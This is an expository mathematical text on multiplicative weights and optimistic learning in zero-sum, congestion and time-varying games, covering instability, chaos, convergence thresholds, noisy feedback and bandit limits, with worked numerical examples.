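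Shrinking steps guarantee convergence in the two-route game but do not produce it here. With a step size of η₁/√n in round n, a small deviation from equilibrium grows roughly as n to the power η₁²/2. At η₁ = 0.5, it doubles whenever the number of rounds increases 256-fold. With a step size of 1/n, the deviation grows by a factor of at most 1.92 in total, but play does not return to equilibrium. The players keep circling more and more slowly, and the number of rounds grows about 535-fold over each loop. Bailey and Piliouras's result that play moves away from equilibrium also covers decreasing step sizes.

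### Drift to the boundary

D keeps rising without limit. Cheung proves this by contradiction. If D stayed below some number, play would remain in a region that excludes both the equilibria and the boundary, where some probability is zero. The payoff variance has a positive minimum in that region, so D would rise by at least a fixed amount every round and eventually exceed that number. It follows that, for any positive level, there is a round after which at least one action always has a probability below that level, though which action it is can change. The proof assumes step sizes of at most 1/4.

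Actions whose probabilities fall close to zero can also become likely again. Let θ be the smallest drop in a player's value of the game, across both players, from removing one of that player's actions. If the game has a unique equilibrium that is interior and the step sizes are below θ/7, Cheung proves that at least two action probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often and also return to θ/7 or more infinitely often. In matching pennies, a player who can only show heads always loses, so θ = 1 and the result applies at any step size below 1/7. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, removing one action lowers the player's value by 1/3, so the result applies at any step size below 1/21.

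The drift slows as play approaches the boundary. A player who almost always shows heads has a small payoff variance, so D rises mainly while a player is switching sides, and each switch adds only about η. Switches also become rarer, because larger log-odds take longer to reverse. By a rough calculation, the log-odds in matching pennies swing between about ±2.8η√n after n rounds. At η = 0.1 and n = 10,000 this is ±28, so each player repeatedly reaches a point where the probability of showing one side of the coin is below one in a billion. A loop then takes about 560 rounds instead of 63.

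In games without an interior equilibrium, the actions that no equilibrium uses first die out under the replicator equation. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that play then circles among the remaining actions. Bailey and Piliouras prove the corresponding result for MWU, which moves away from equilibrium within the smaller set of actions. If the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, only one action per player remains, and play settles. This happens in chess-like games with a clear best move for each side, but not in games where players must stay unpredictable.

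Random payoffs do not stop the drift to the boundary either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves this for players who see only sampled actions.

### What still converges

Although the strategies cycle, their long-run averages form an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret bound implies that either player could gain at most about η by deviating from these averages, or 0.1 at η = 0.1 on a payoff scale two units wide. Cheung points out that this argument leaves open whether the averages converge exactly when the step size is fixed.

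In matching pennies they appear to do better than the bound. The summation argument from the two-route game gives, after n rounds,

average of y = 1/2 + (total change in the log-odds of x) / (4ηn)

With swings of 2.8η√n, the step size cancels out and the error is at most about 0.7/√n, or 0.007 after 10,000 rounds. A program that needs only an approximate solution of a zero-sum game can therefore run MWU and report the averages, despite the instability.

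Averages are less useful when each round matters on its own. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) gives the example of two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing from one extreme to the other.

### Volume expansion and chaos

Cheung and Piliouras go further and argue that play is not just unstable but unpredictable. Like Mertikopoulos and colleagues, they follow a small set of starting points in the space of cumulative payoffs. In matching pennies, the two log-odds are enough to describe this space, and one round of MWU multiplies a small area around (x, y) by

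1 + 16η²x(1−x)y(1−y)

The area stays the same under the replicator equation but always grows under MWU. At the equilibrium, each step multiplies it by 1 + η². For larger zero-sum games, the extra term is approximately η² times another variance, which measures how much the payoffs depend on the combination of the two players' actions rather than on each action separately.

Cheung and Piliouras derive from this growth a sensitive dependence on the starting point, which they call Lyapunov chaos. They measure it by the Lyapunov time, the number of rounds it takes a tiny gap between two starting points to double, and show that this time is at most of order 1/η². For example, near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the gap doubles in 139 rounds at η = 0.1. The result also holds if the players use different rules from a subfamily of follow-the-regularized-leader, different step sizes, or slowly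 decreasing step sizes.

*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) uses the same growth to show that play cannot be confined to a region of strategies away from the boundary. If a small open set of starting points never left such a region, its volume in payoff space would grow exponentially for a small enough step size η. But with payoffs between −1 and 1, no cumulative payoff can change by more than η per round, so the set always fits into a box whose sides grow only linearly. The set's volume would eventually exceed the box's, which is impossible. Every open set of starting points therefore contains some from which play leaves the region.

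The same paper proves that, in almost all zero-sum games, starts arbitrarily close to the equilibrium lead to states where both players put nearly all their probability on a single action. The theorem requires extremely small steps. For matching pennies and a threshold of 99%, η must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. Simulations show the effect at ordinary step sizes. Cheung and Piliouras ran rock-paper-scissors at η = 0.005, with one player starting at probabilities of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45 and the other at 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. In a stretch of 30,000 rounds shortly before round two million, both players chose one action at least 99.5% of the time during 22 periods of about 350 rounds each, which together made up about a quarter of the stretch.

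"Chaos" in this theorem describes the cumulative payoffs, not the strategies. One example is the set of states in the payoff space where both players' second actions are ahead by at least z and every coordinate is between 0 and 3z. As z grows, the volume of this set goes to infinity, but the corresponding strategies all approach the point where both players always choose their second action. An observer who sees only the strategies would therefore find them easier to predict as the volume grows.

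Strategies can move apart without looking irregular. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, nearby starts separate because they all follow the same smooth outward spiral. Li-Yorke chaos in the two-route game requires the map to fold an interval back over itself as well as stretch it, and volume expansion establishes only the stretching.

In matching pennies, the stretching also weakens as play moves away from the equilibrium. At x = y = 0.99, the extra area per round is about 640 times smaller than at the equilibrium. Since MWU drives play towards the boundary, the doubling time of 139 rounds describes the early part of a run better than the late part. The drift away from equilibrium is therefore better supported than the claim that nobody could forecast play. In a game this small, a forecaster who knew the players' log-odds to a few decimal places could predict many loops ahead.

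### Optimistic MWU

A small change to the rule reverses the drift. Optimistic MWU counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before:

new log-odds = old log-odds + η × (2 × latest payoff difference − previous payoff difference)

The expression in brackets equals the latest payoff difference plus its most recent change. It is a guess at the next difference, assuming the trend continues.

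In matching pennies near equilibrium, v changes by about −ηu each round, so optimism changes the update of u from u + ηv to approximately u + ηv − η²u. The extra term pulls play toward equilibrium by a fraction η² of its distance each round. The sideways step pushes play away by a fraction of only η²/2, so overall play moves closer by a fraction of about η²/2 per round.

The exact threshold comes from writing the two log-odds as one complex number z = u + iv. The updates then combine into

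zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − iη(2zₙ − zₙ₋₁)

Solutions that change by a constant factor λ per round must satisfy λ² − (1 − 2iη)λ − iη = 0, so

λ = ½ [1 − 2iη ± √(1 − 4η²)]

Play converges near equilibrium if both values of λ have an absolute value below 1. For η up to 1/2, the larger one satisfies |λ|² = ½[1 + √(1 − 4η²)], which is below 1. For η above 1/2, the square root becomes imaginary and

|λ|² = ¼ [1 + (2η + √(4η² − 1))²]

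This reaches 1 when 2η + √(4η² − 1) = √3, which gives η = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

| Step size η | Deviation under MWU | Deviation under optimistic MWU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | doubles in 13,900 rounds | halves in 13,900 rounds |
| 0.1 | doubles in 139 rounds | halves in 137 rounds |
| 0.5 | doubles in 6 rounds | halves in about 2 rounds |
| 0.6 | doubles in 5 rounds | doubles in 12 rounds |

So the optimistic rule, unlike the plain rule, has a stability threshold in matching pennies. Very small steps are again a poor choice, because the contraction shrinks with η². Convergence in this game is fastest at η = 1/2, slightly below the threshold.

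### From one game to all zero-sum games

*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that the last iterate of optimistic MWU converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved a rate of convergence under the same assumption. A game with randomly drawn payoffs has a unique equilibrium with probability one, but games designed by people often have several, for instance when two actions are interchangeable.

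*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, June 2026) removes this assumption. It proves convergence for every smooth convex-concave problem in which two players choose probabilities. The function in such a problem is convex in the strategy of the player who minimizes it and concave in the strategy of the player who maximizes it. Zero-sum games are the special case where the function is linear in each strategy. The step size must be below 1/(3L), where L bounds how fast the players' gradients change as the strategies change. For a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, L is at most 1, so any fixed η below 1/3 is small enough. For matching pennies, this limit is a little over half the local threshold of 0.577, but it guarantees convergence from every start that gives all actions positive probability.

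The proof begins with an argument that Leonid Popov published in 1980 for the optimistic version of gradient descent. Relative entropy to any equilibrium, plus a small correction, never increases, and the changes in play from round to round go to zero. For gradient descent this is almost enough, since play can only come to rest at a solution. MWU can also slow down because a tiny probability hardly changes in absolute terms, even if its action is much better than the others. Orabona therefore had to show that play does not come to rest near a point where some neglected action is better.

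ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the missing step. Suppose play keeps returning to such a point. Whenever play is near the point, the neglected action's probability grows by at least a fixed factor per round. Each round of growth also uses up relative entropy in proportion to that probability, and the total available is finite. After a sufficiently late visit, play would therefore stay near the point forever. But then the neglected action's probability would keep multiplying, which would carry play away from the point. This contradiction shows that every resting point is an equilibrium.

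Orabona's theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. According to Orabona, Yang Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that the last iterate of optimistic MWU can converge arbitrarily slowly even in simple matrix games. One cause is an equilibrium near the boundary, where strategies react weakly to changes in log-odds. For example, if the first player's payoffs are 1 and −0.98 in the first row and −0.98 and −0.96 in the second, each player chooses the first action with probability 0.01 at equilibrium. At η = 0.1, a deviation then takes about 354,000 rounds to halve, compared with 137 in matching pennies. Moving the equilibrium closer to the boundary makes this time arbitrarily long. The two theorems are compatible because every run can converge even if no single time limit holds for all runs.

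Other work tries to speed up convergence. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) reports that under optimistic MWU, relative entropy falls by order η³ per round as play approaches an approximate equilibrium. It proposes a rule in which players first compute near-best replies to each other and then update against them, and proves that this rule makes the approach faster in games with a unique equilibrium. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) studies harmonic games, a class with conflicting interests that includes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. The linear rate in its title means that the remaining distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

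Discounting can also stop the spiral. If players forget a fraction σ of their log-odds every round, a small deviation in matching pennies changes by a factor of √((1−σ)² + η²). This is below 1 when

η² < 2σ − σ²

At η = 0.1, forgetting just over 0.5% per round is enough for play to settle. With a fixed σ, play therefore settles if the step size is small enough, which never happens without forgetting. As in the two-route game, the pull towards even play shifts the resting point if the equilibrium is uneven. Some large-scale training methods rely on a similar pull towards a reference strategy.

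### Optimism outside zero-sum games

Cheung and Piliouras found in 2020 that the advantage of optimism does not carry over to coordination games, in which both players get the same payoff. For small steps, the two rules change volume in opposite ways:

| Game | MWU | Optimistic MWU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | volume grows | volume shrinks |
| Coordination | volume shrinks | volume grows |

"Chaos, Extremism and Optimism" concludes that optimistic MWU is chaotic in coordination games in the same sense that plain MWU is chaotic in zero-sum games, and describes this as a kind of no-free-lunch result.

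This is less bad for optimism than it sounds. When the two friends choosing a café both start near the coin-tossing equilibrium with η = 0.1, a shared leaning towards one café grows by 5.0% per round under MWU and by 5.2% under the optimistic rule. Opposite leanings shrink by 5.0% and 4.8%. Multiplying the growth and shrinkage factors gives the change in area, which is a fall of 0.25% per round under MWU and a rise of 0.25% under the optimistic rule. Under both rules, the friends still leave the coin-tossing equilibrium and end up at the same café, which is what they want.

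A more practical drawback of optimism is that it amplifies overshooting. In the two-route game, suppose that the crowd alternates between too many and too few drivers on route 1, so that the latest and previous cost differences are equal in size but opposite in sign. Twice the latest minus the previous is then three times the latest, so the optimistic rule reacts three times as strongly as plain MWU. The equilibrium therefore loses stability at a local gain k of 2/3 instead of 2. With equal routes, the threshold for the effective step size falls from 8 to about 2.7.

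## Noisy payoffs and changing opponents

The results so far mostly assume that agents learn the exact expected cost of every action and that the game stays the same. Real drivers see one day's traffic, which depends partly on chance, and new housing or roadworks can move the equilibrium while drivers are still learning.

With noisy payoffs and a constant step size, the agents react to every new error, so play usually never settles. It is then more useful to study the long-run distribution, which is the share of rounds that play spends in each region. If the step size shrinks over time, the errors can average out and play may settle.

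### Noise in the two-route game

Suppose all drivers observe the deviation x − b with a random error of mean zero and variance σ², independent from round to round. Near equilibrium, one round of MWU gives

new deviation = (1 − k) × old deviation − k × error

The old deviation and the new error are independent, so their variances add. In the long run x has the same variance V before and after the round, so V = (1−k)²V + k²σ². Solving for V gives

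V = kσ² / (2 − k)

The drivers' random choices are one source of such errors. If 100 drivers each take route 1 with probability 0.5, the share of drivers on that route on a given day has a standard deviation of 0.05. The last column of the table uses this value for σ.

| Local gain k | Variance of x | Standard deviation of x at σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05σ² | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.33σ² | 0.029 |
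| 1 | σ² | 0.050 |
| 1.5 | 3σ² | 0.087 |
| 1.9 | 19σ² | 0.218 |

Without noise, play would converge for any k below 2, but above k = 1 the crowd amplifies the noise. With 100 drivers and equal routes, random choices raise the average travel cost by about 1% at k = 0.1 and by about 20% at k = 1.9. These illustrative figures assume a linear response, which overstates the swings in the last row because a given change in log-odds moves the probability less when x is far from 1/2.

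Private errors, which differ between drivers, cancel out in the total traffic of a large crowd. But each driver's log-odds add up that driver's own errors, so the gap between any two drivers' log-odds becomes a random walk. Over time the crowd splits into drivers who nearly always take route 1 and drivers who nearly always take route 2. These drivers react little to costs, which lowers the local gain and makes this crowd more stable. With equal routes, a = 4 and private errors of standard deviation 0.1, k falls from 1 to about 0.36 within 100 rounds.

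A shrinking step removes the effect of shared noise if the equilibrium does not move. When the local gain in round n is 1/n, the deviation equals minus the average of all errors so far, and its variance is σ²/n. This schedule satisfies the usual Robbins–Monro conditions for stochastic approximation, which require the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. Steps proportional to 1/√n violate the second condition, but in this game the variance still goes to zero and is about half the current gain times σ².

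### An equilibrium that moves

Now let the equilibrium split b rise by d every round. Play follows it at a distance, because each round closes only a fraction k of the gap while the equilibrium moves on by d. The two balance when the gap is d/k. The mean squared distance from equilibrium is the squared lag plus the variance from noise, which for small k is approximately

d²/k² + kσ²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best gain:

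k³ = 4d²/σ²

With d = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.01 and k is about 0.22.

| Local gain k | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Root-mean-square distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.032 | 0.203 |
| 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.346 | 0.346 |

This too is a linear illustration, since b cannot rise forever and k depends on b. The distance in the linear model is smallest at k = 0.20, but it is almost the same at k = 0.22. For equal routes, a gain of 0.22 means an effective step size of 0.88, about a ninth of the stability threshold. The best step size increases with drift, but less than proportionally. If drift is eight times as fast, the best gain is about four times as large.

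The best gain depends on how b moves as well as how fast. If b moves up or down at random with a standard deviation of d per round, its moves partly cancel, and the best gain is about d/σ, which is 0.05 in the example instead of 0.22.

When the equilibrium drifts steadily, shrinking steps eventually become too small to keep up with it. With a gain of 1/n in round n, play stays near the average of all past equilibria, which lags the current one by about dn/2, where d is the drift per round. At d = 0.01, the lag reaches 0.25 after 50 rounds and keeps growing.

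### Concentration and escape

How far do these formulas extend to other games? Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, study the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family with noisy feedback. Let v(x) list the gradient of each player's payoff with respect to that player's own strategy. A game is strongly monotone if there is a positive number μ such that, for any two states x and x′,

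(v(x′) − v(x)) · (x′ − x) ≤ −μ × (distance between x and x′)²

A game is null-monotone if the left-hand side is always zero. When the equilibrium is interior, the players' combined learning direction always has a component towards it in a strongly monotone game, but is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium in a null-monotone game. Competition between firms that choose how much to produce is strongly monotone when the price falls linearly with total output, and the cost difference in the two-route crowd satisfies the same inequality. Matching pennies and all other two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions are null-monotone.

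Lotidis and colleagues start with two games in continuous time, in which each player chooses a number and follows a noisy gradient. In the first, one player pays the other the product of the two numbers. Without noise, play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. With noise of strength σ, the mean squared distance grows by 2σ² per unit of time, and no long-run distribution exists. Play returns to any given distance with probability one, but the average wait is infinite. In the second game, each player's payoff falls with the square of their own number. The mean squared distance then approaches σ², and the long-run distribution is a bell curve around the equilibrium.

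For discrete rounds with a constant step size γ, their theorem for strongly monotone games uses a radius

r₀ = √(γ(σ² + β²)/(μK))

where β is a smoothness constant of the payoffs and K measures how strongly the penalty curves. For any larger radius r, the average time until play comes within r of equilibrium is at most

F₀ / (μγ(r² − r₀²))

where F₀ is the starting distance, measured for MWU by relative entropy. If the equilibrium is interior and the region of radius r stays clear of the boundary, the long-run share of rounds within r is at least 1 − r₀²/r². Play therefore spends at least 75% of rounds within 2r₀ and at least 89% within 3r₀.

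The radius grows with the square root of the step size, as the standard deviation does in the two-route formula when k is small. But the bounds are loose. Because of β, the radius stays positive even without noise, although small steps would then bring play all the way to equilibrium. The time bound is also loose. If γ falls to a quarter of its value, r₀ halves, but the bound on the time to come within 2r₀ rises sixteenfold, while in the linear model the time to close most of the gap rises only a little more than fourfold.

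Their simulations use a two-player game with its equilibrium at (20/33, 14/33). In 100,000 runs of 100 rounds each, at step sizes of 0.1 and 0.5 and noise levels of 0.5 and 1, final states cluster more tightly around the equilibrium when the step size or the noise level is smaller. Another set covers six step sizes from 0.01 to 0.5 and five noise levels from 0.01 to 1, with 100 runs of 10,000 rounds per combination. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the distances from equilibrium. Based on a linear calculation, the typical distance at noise level 1 should be about 0.03 for a step size of 0.01, 0.10 for 0.1 and 0.23 for 0.5.

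Noise can also make long-run play independent of the starting point. In the two-route game, play can settle into either of two cycles, depending on where it starts. If all drivers see costs with a shared error that can take any value, such as a normally distributed one, an error will eventually move play from one cycle to the other. Since the log-odds always return from extreme values, play has a single long-run distribution wherever it starts. If the noise is weak, however, a switch may take longer than anyone would observe.

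For null-monotone games, Lotidis and colleagues prove that the expected distance from equilibrium, in the sense of F, grows without limit. Their discrete-time theorem assumes a property that gradient ascent on an unbounded space has but MWU lacks, because log-odds affect probabilities less and less near the boundary. For MWU, the relative-entropy argument from the noiseless case fills the gap. The expected change in D per round is now about

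(η²/2) × (variance of the payoffs + variance added by noise)

summed over both players. The second term remains even at equilibrium, so noise alone is enough to start the outward drift. In matching pennies with η = 0.1 and an independent error of standard deviation 1 in every payoff, players who start exactly at equilibrium have log-odds with a standard deviation of at least 1.4 after 100 rounds. This corresponds to probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2. In the paper's own simulations of matching pennies, final states pile up near the corners at step sizes of 0.1 and 0.2 and noise levels of 1 and 2.

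Shrinking the steps does not fix the plain rule here. According to the paper, a similar result holds for any schedule of shrinking step sizes whose squares have an infinite sum, which includes 1/√n. With steps of 1/n, the total effect of the noise is finite, but the rule still does not pull play back toward equilibrium.

### Several equilibria and small steps

Strongly monotone games have only one equilibrium, but congestion games with separate agents often have many. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) asked in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* which of them MWU selects when steps are small. They define a mixed equilibrium as weakly stable if, whenever one player commits to any action in its mix, every other player remains indifferent between the actions in its own mix. With two agents and two bins, the coin-tossing equilibrium is not weakly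 stable, because once one agent commits to bin 1, the other prefers bin 2.

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos proved that the distribution of play converges to the weakly stable equilibria in every congestion game. If the resource costs are drawn independently at random, these equilibria are all pure with probability one. The players may use different step sizes, provided each is small enough. Palaiopanos and colleagues later showed that large constant steps can produce cycles and chaos.

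Which equilibrium the agents reach can matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 agents each place one job on one of 1,000 identical machines. In a pure equilibrium, every machine has one job. If every agent picks a machine uniformly at random, which is also an equilibrium, the busiest machine usually has five or six jobs.

Noise helps with this selection. If two agents start with identical probabilities but their payoffs contain different errors, a gap opens between their log-odds. Near the coin-tossing equilibrium, this gap grows by 2.5% per round at η = 0.1, so a gap of 0.001 reaches 1 in about 280 rounds. Once the agents have separated, play can settle even with a constant step size. Each agent's own bin costs 0.5 less than the other, which adds 0.05 to its log-odds every round. Over 10,000 rounds this adds up to 500, while random errors of standard deviation 1 in the cost difference add up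 to only about 10.

*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) analyzes MWU with shrinking steps in congestion games, weighting each round's regret by its step size. The weighted average regret goes to zero if the sum of the squared steps becomes negligible compared with the sum of the steps. A schedule of 1/√n meets this condition, since after T rounds the sum of the squared steps is about ln T and the sum of the steps is about 2√T. A constant step does not meet it, because the ratio of the two sums always equals the step size.

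### Two step sizes for optimistic learning

Optimistic learning, which stops the spiral in matching pennies, uses the latest payoff to guess the next one. With noise, the guess may be wrong. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) splits each round into two steps. The agent uses the previous feedback to take a look-ahead step of size γ, which determines what it plays. It then uses the new feedback to take an update step of size η, which determines where the next round starts. Plain optimistic learning uses the same size for both steps.

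In their example, one player chooses θ to minimize the product θφ and the other chooses φ to maximize it. Each round, both players receive the gradient of either 3θφ or −θφ, with equal probability. The gradients are correct on average, and the noise is multiplicative, meaning it shrinks in proportion to the gradient as play approaches equilibrium. Plain optimism still diverges, whether the steps are constant or decreasing. A look-ahead step ten times as large as the update step stabilizes play.

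A short calculation shows why. Let s² be the variance of the noise relative to the squared gradient, which is 4 here. For small steps, the expected squared distance from equilibrium changes in one round by a fraction of about

−2ηγ + η²(1 + s²)

The first term is the inward pull of the look-ahead step. The second is the outward drift from following a tangent, which noise increases. With equal steps, the sum is −η² without noise and +3η² with it. With noise, play moves inward once γ exceeds 2.5η. The theorem requires a larger ratio of γ to η, 2(1+s²), which is 10 here, and also places upper limits on γ.

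Under these conditions, Hsieh and colleagues prove that play converges to equilibrium with probability one and that each player's expected regret stays below a fixed number forever. If the noise is instead additive, meaning that it persists at equilibrium, regret grows roughly as √T, and both steps have to shrink, with the update step shrinking faster than the look-ahead step.

These theorems cover games in which strategies are unrestricted numbers, and the paper leaves finite games with sampled payoffs to later work. In matching pennies, sampling produces the less favorable kind of noise. If a player observes only the side the opponent showed, each payoff is 1 or −1, and its variance is largest when the opponent is at equilibrium.

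### Learning from one's own payoff alone

Many agents see only the payoff of the action they took, a setting called bandit feedback. EXP3, the variant of MWU for such agents, divides the observed cost by the probability of the chosen action and records zero for all other actions. If an action has cost c and probability p, its recorded cost is c/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so the mean is c and the variance is c²(1/p − 1). An action with cost 1 and probability 0.01 gets a recorded cost of 100 when the agent tries it. At η = 0.1, that single trial lowers the action's log-weight by 10, so a step size that produces small updates under full information can produce very large ones under bandit feedback.

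*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows that bandit feedback also limits how fast the last iterate can converge in zero-sum games. The distance from equilibrium is measured by the exploitability gap, the total that both players could gain by switching to best replies. After T rounds, this gap can fall as 1/√T for time-averaged strategies, but for the strategies actually in play, no pair of learners can guarantee that its root-mean-square value falls faster than T^(−1/4) unless they communicate or see each other's actions. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the averages and 100 million for the last iterate.

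The proof uses games with two actions per player. If the first player chooses action 1, the probability of losing is 2/3 − ε or 1/3 + ε, depending on the opponent's action. With action 2, it is 1/3 or 2/3. At equilibrium the opponent always mixes evenly, but the first player should choose action 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.588 for ε = 0.05 and 0.435 for ε = −0.05. The first player therefore has to learn the sign of ε. This is impossible against an even mix, because both actions then lose half the time whatever ε is. If the opponent's mix is off by δ, the losses differ between the two games by an amount proportional to δε, and each round adds evidence in proportion to (δε)². As the opponent converges to equilibrium, δ shrinks and the evidence added per round falls toward zero.

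Fiegel and colleagues match this limit, up to logarithmic factors, with a scheme in which both players explore in the same rounds and otherwise play their best current estimate. If they explore in round t with probability 1/√t, they have explored about 2√t times by then. The squared error of the estimate is then of order 1/√t, and exploration adds a mean squared gap of the same order, so the root-mean-square gap is of order t^(−1/4). If only the mean gap matters, they can explore more often, with probability t^(−1/3), and the mean gap also falls as t^(−1/3). The scheme requires a shared random number at the start and an average over the exploration rounds. A second algorithm, a version of EXP3 with a strong pull towards uniform play, needs neither, but the players must know the number of rounds in advance or restart it at intervals.

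The best earlier guarantee for the root-mean-square gap was T^(−1/6). *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies Markov games, where the players' actions also influence which game they face next. It cites work that uses a log-barrier penalty to reach the optimal rate in ordinary matrix games. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024) studies rules for congestion games whose required number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

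### Games that change for outside reasons

*Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018) distinguishes games that approach a limit from games that keep changing. Agents can shrink their steps if the game approaches its limit fast enough, but they have to keep learning if it keeps changing.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, study the second case for zero-sum games. The players use optimistic gradient descent with a constant step of 1/(4L), where L is an upper limit on the size of the payoff matrices. Let gₜ be the most that either player could gain by deviating in round t. The theorem bounds the sum of its squares:

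g₁² + … + g_T² ≤ constant × (1 + movement of the equilibria + movement of the payoffs)

The bound depends on the total distance the equilibria travel and the sum of the squared changes in payoffs. If both totals grow more slowly than T, the average gap goes to zero and almost all rounds are close to equilibrium. Under steady drift, the totals grow in proportion to T, and the bound on the average gap levels off above zero, as the lag d/k does in the two-route model.

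Exact equilibria can jump even when the game hardly changes. If two actions take turns being better by 0.001, the best action switches every round, although an agent that stays with either one never loses more than 0.001 in a round. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore let the measure follow approximate equilibria and add a term for their inaccuracy. Their bound also improves when payoffs curve strongly towards a single equilibrium and each game lasts enough rounds. The distances between successive equilibria are then squared as well, so 100 moves of 0.01 add up to 0.01 instead of 1.

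In potential games, which include congestion games, plain gradient descent with a small step is enough. Each round lowers the potential by an amount related to the squared gap g², and only a change in the game can raise it. The sum of squared gaps is therefore at most on the order of the initial potential plus all increases caused by changes in the game.

Periodic changes in a game can keep time-averaged play away from the equilibrium even if the equilibrium stays fixed. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) prove this in continuous time in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*. One example is a version of matching pennies in which the players regularly swap the roles of matcher and mismatcher. Play moves along an arc around the equilibrium, then retraces it after the swap, so average play stays on the arc's side of the equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues also show that, from almost every starting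 point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, and that with two players, average payoffs converge to the average value of the games in one period. Under MWU with a finite step, the swap reverses the direction of rotation, but play keeps drifting away from the equilibrium.

Optimistic learning is vulnerable when the game changes between rounds, because it predicts the next payoff from the previous one, which came from a different game. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023) compares it with the extra-gradient method, in which agents take a trial step, observe the payoffs there and use them to take the real step from their starting point. Both payoffs in a round come from the same game. Extra-gradient converges in periodic games where optimistic learning fails to, and *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained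 Periodic Games* (2024) extends this result from unconstrained to constrained strategies.

When the roles in matching pennies swap every round and η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium near the center grows by about 0.5% per round under plain MWU and by 1.5% under the optimistic rule, but shrinks by 0.5% under extra-gradient. Extra-gradient needs a second observation of payoffs in every round, which drivers who travel once a day cannot get.

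### Opponents that change because they learn

A learning opponent's strategy also changes over time, at a speed that depends on the step size. If both players in matching pennies halve their steps, each adapts half as fast to an opponent who is changing half as fast. Each stays as far behind the other as before, so their strategies trace a loop of the same size in twice the time. Smaller steps for all players reduce noise but do not make learning opponents easier to track.

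Learning opponents are more predictable than an arbitrary environment. Hsieh and colleagues designed a method that adjusts its own step sizes, with a parameter q between 0 and 1/4 that controls the size of the look-ahead step. Lowering q improves the regret bound against arbitrary opponents, which is of order T^(1/2+q), but worsens the bound for when all players use the method and the noise is multiplicative, which is a constant of order exp(1/(2q)). Ignoring other factors, for T = 10,000 the two bounds are 1,000 and about 7 at q = 1/4, and about 160 and 22,000 at q = 0.05. The paper leaves open what happens when only some of the players use the method.

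In the two-route game, an agent may not know whether costs keep changing because the equilibrium is moving or because the crowd is overshooting. A moving equilibrium can call for larger steps, while overshooting calls for smaller ones. Daily traffic counts can help distinguish the two. In the linear model with a fixed equilibrium and random daily choices, the correlation between successive days' counts is −k/2, which is −0.05 at k = 0.1 and −0.95 at k = 1.9. Overshooting therefore makes the counts alternate above and below their long-run average, while a slowly moving equilibrium keeps them on one side of it for many days in a row.

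## Simulations of random and many-player games

Most proofs about learning in games concern examples chosen because the mathematics is manageable. To estimate how common instability is, researchers draw games at random, simulate players learning in them, and record how often play settles.

### Chaos without steps

This line of work began with *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (2002), in which Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied a generalized form of rock-paper-scissors under the replicator equation, which has no step size. In the zero-sum version, some starting points lead to regular motion and others to chaos, so large steps are not the only cause of chaos.

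Matching pennies is too small for chaos, because play follows a closed loop. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has two free probabilities, so the two players together have four. The sum D of the players' relative entropies is constant, which leaves three dimensions, the minimum for chaos in smooth continuous motion.

Bielawski and colleagues point out that this kind of chaos does not hurt the players in the long run, because each still receives the value of the game on average. But in the two-route game, chaos leaves the drivers worse off on average.

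In games that are not zero-sum, Sato and his co-authors found chaotic transients, stretches of irregular play that eventually end. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2003) then added discounting, so that the players forget old payoffs, and found that play can be drawn to a limit cycle or a chaotic attractor. Discounting can prevent chaos in the two-route game, but it does not do so in general.

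### Drawing games at random

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied random games with 50 actions per player instead of one small game. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this to games with more players. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the payoffs that predicts whether play will settle.

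All three studies draw the payoffs from a normal distribution and keep them fixed while the players learn. With two players, Γ is the correlation between their payoffs for the same outcome, and it measures how opposed their interests are. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical.

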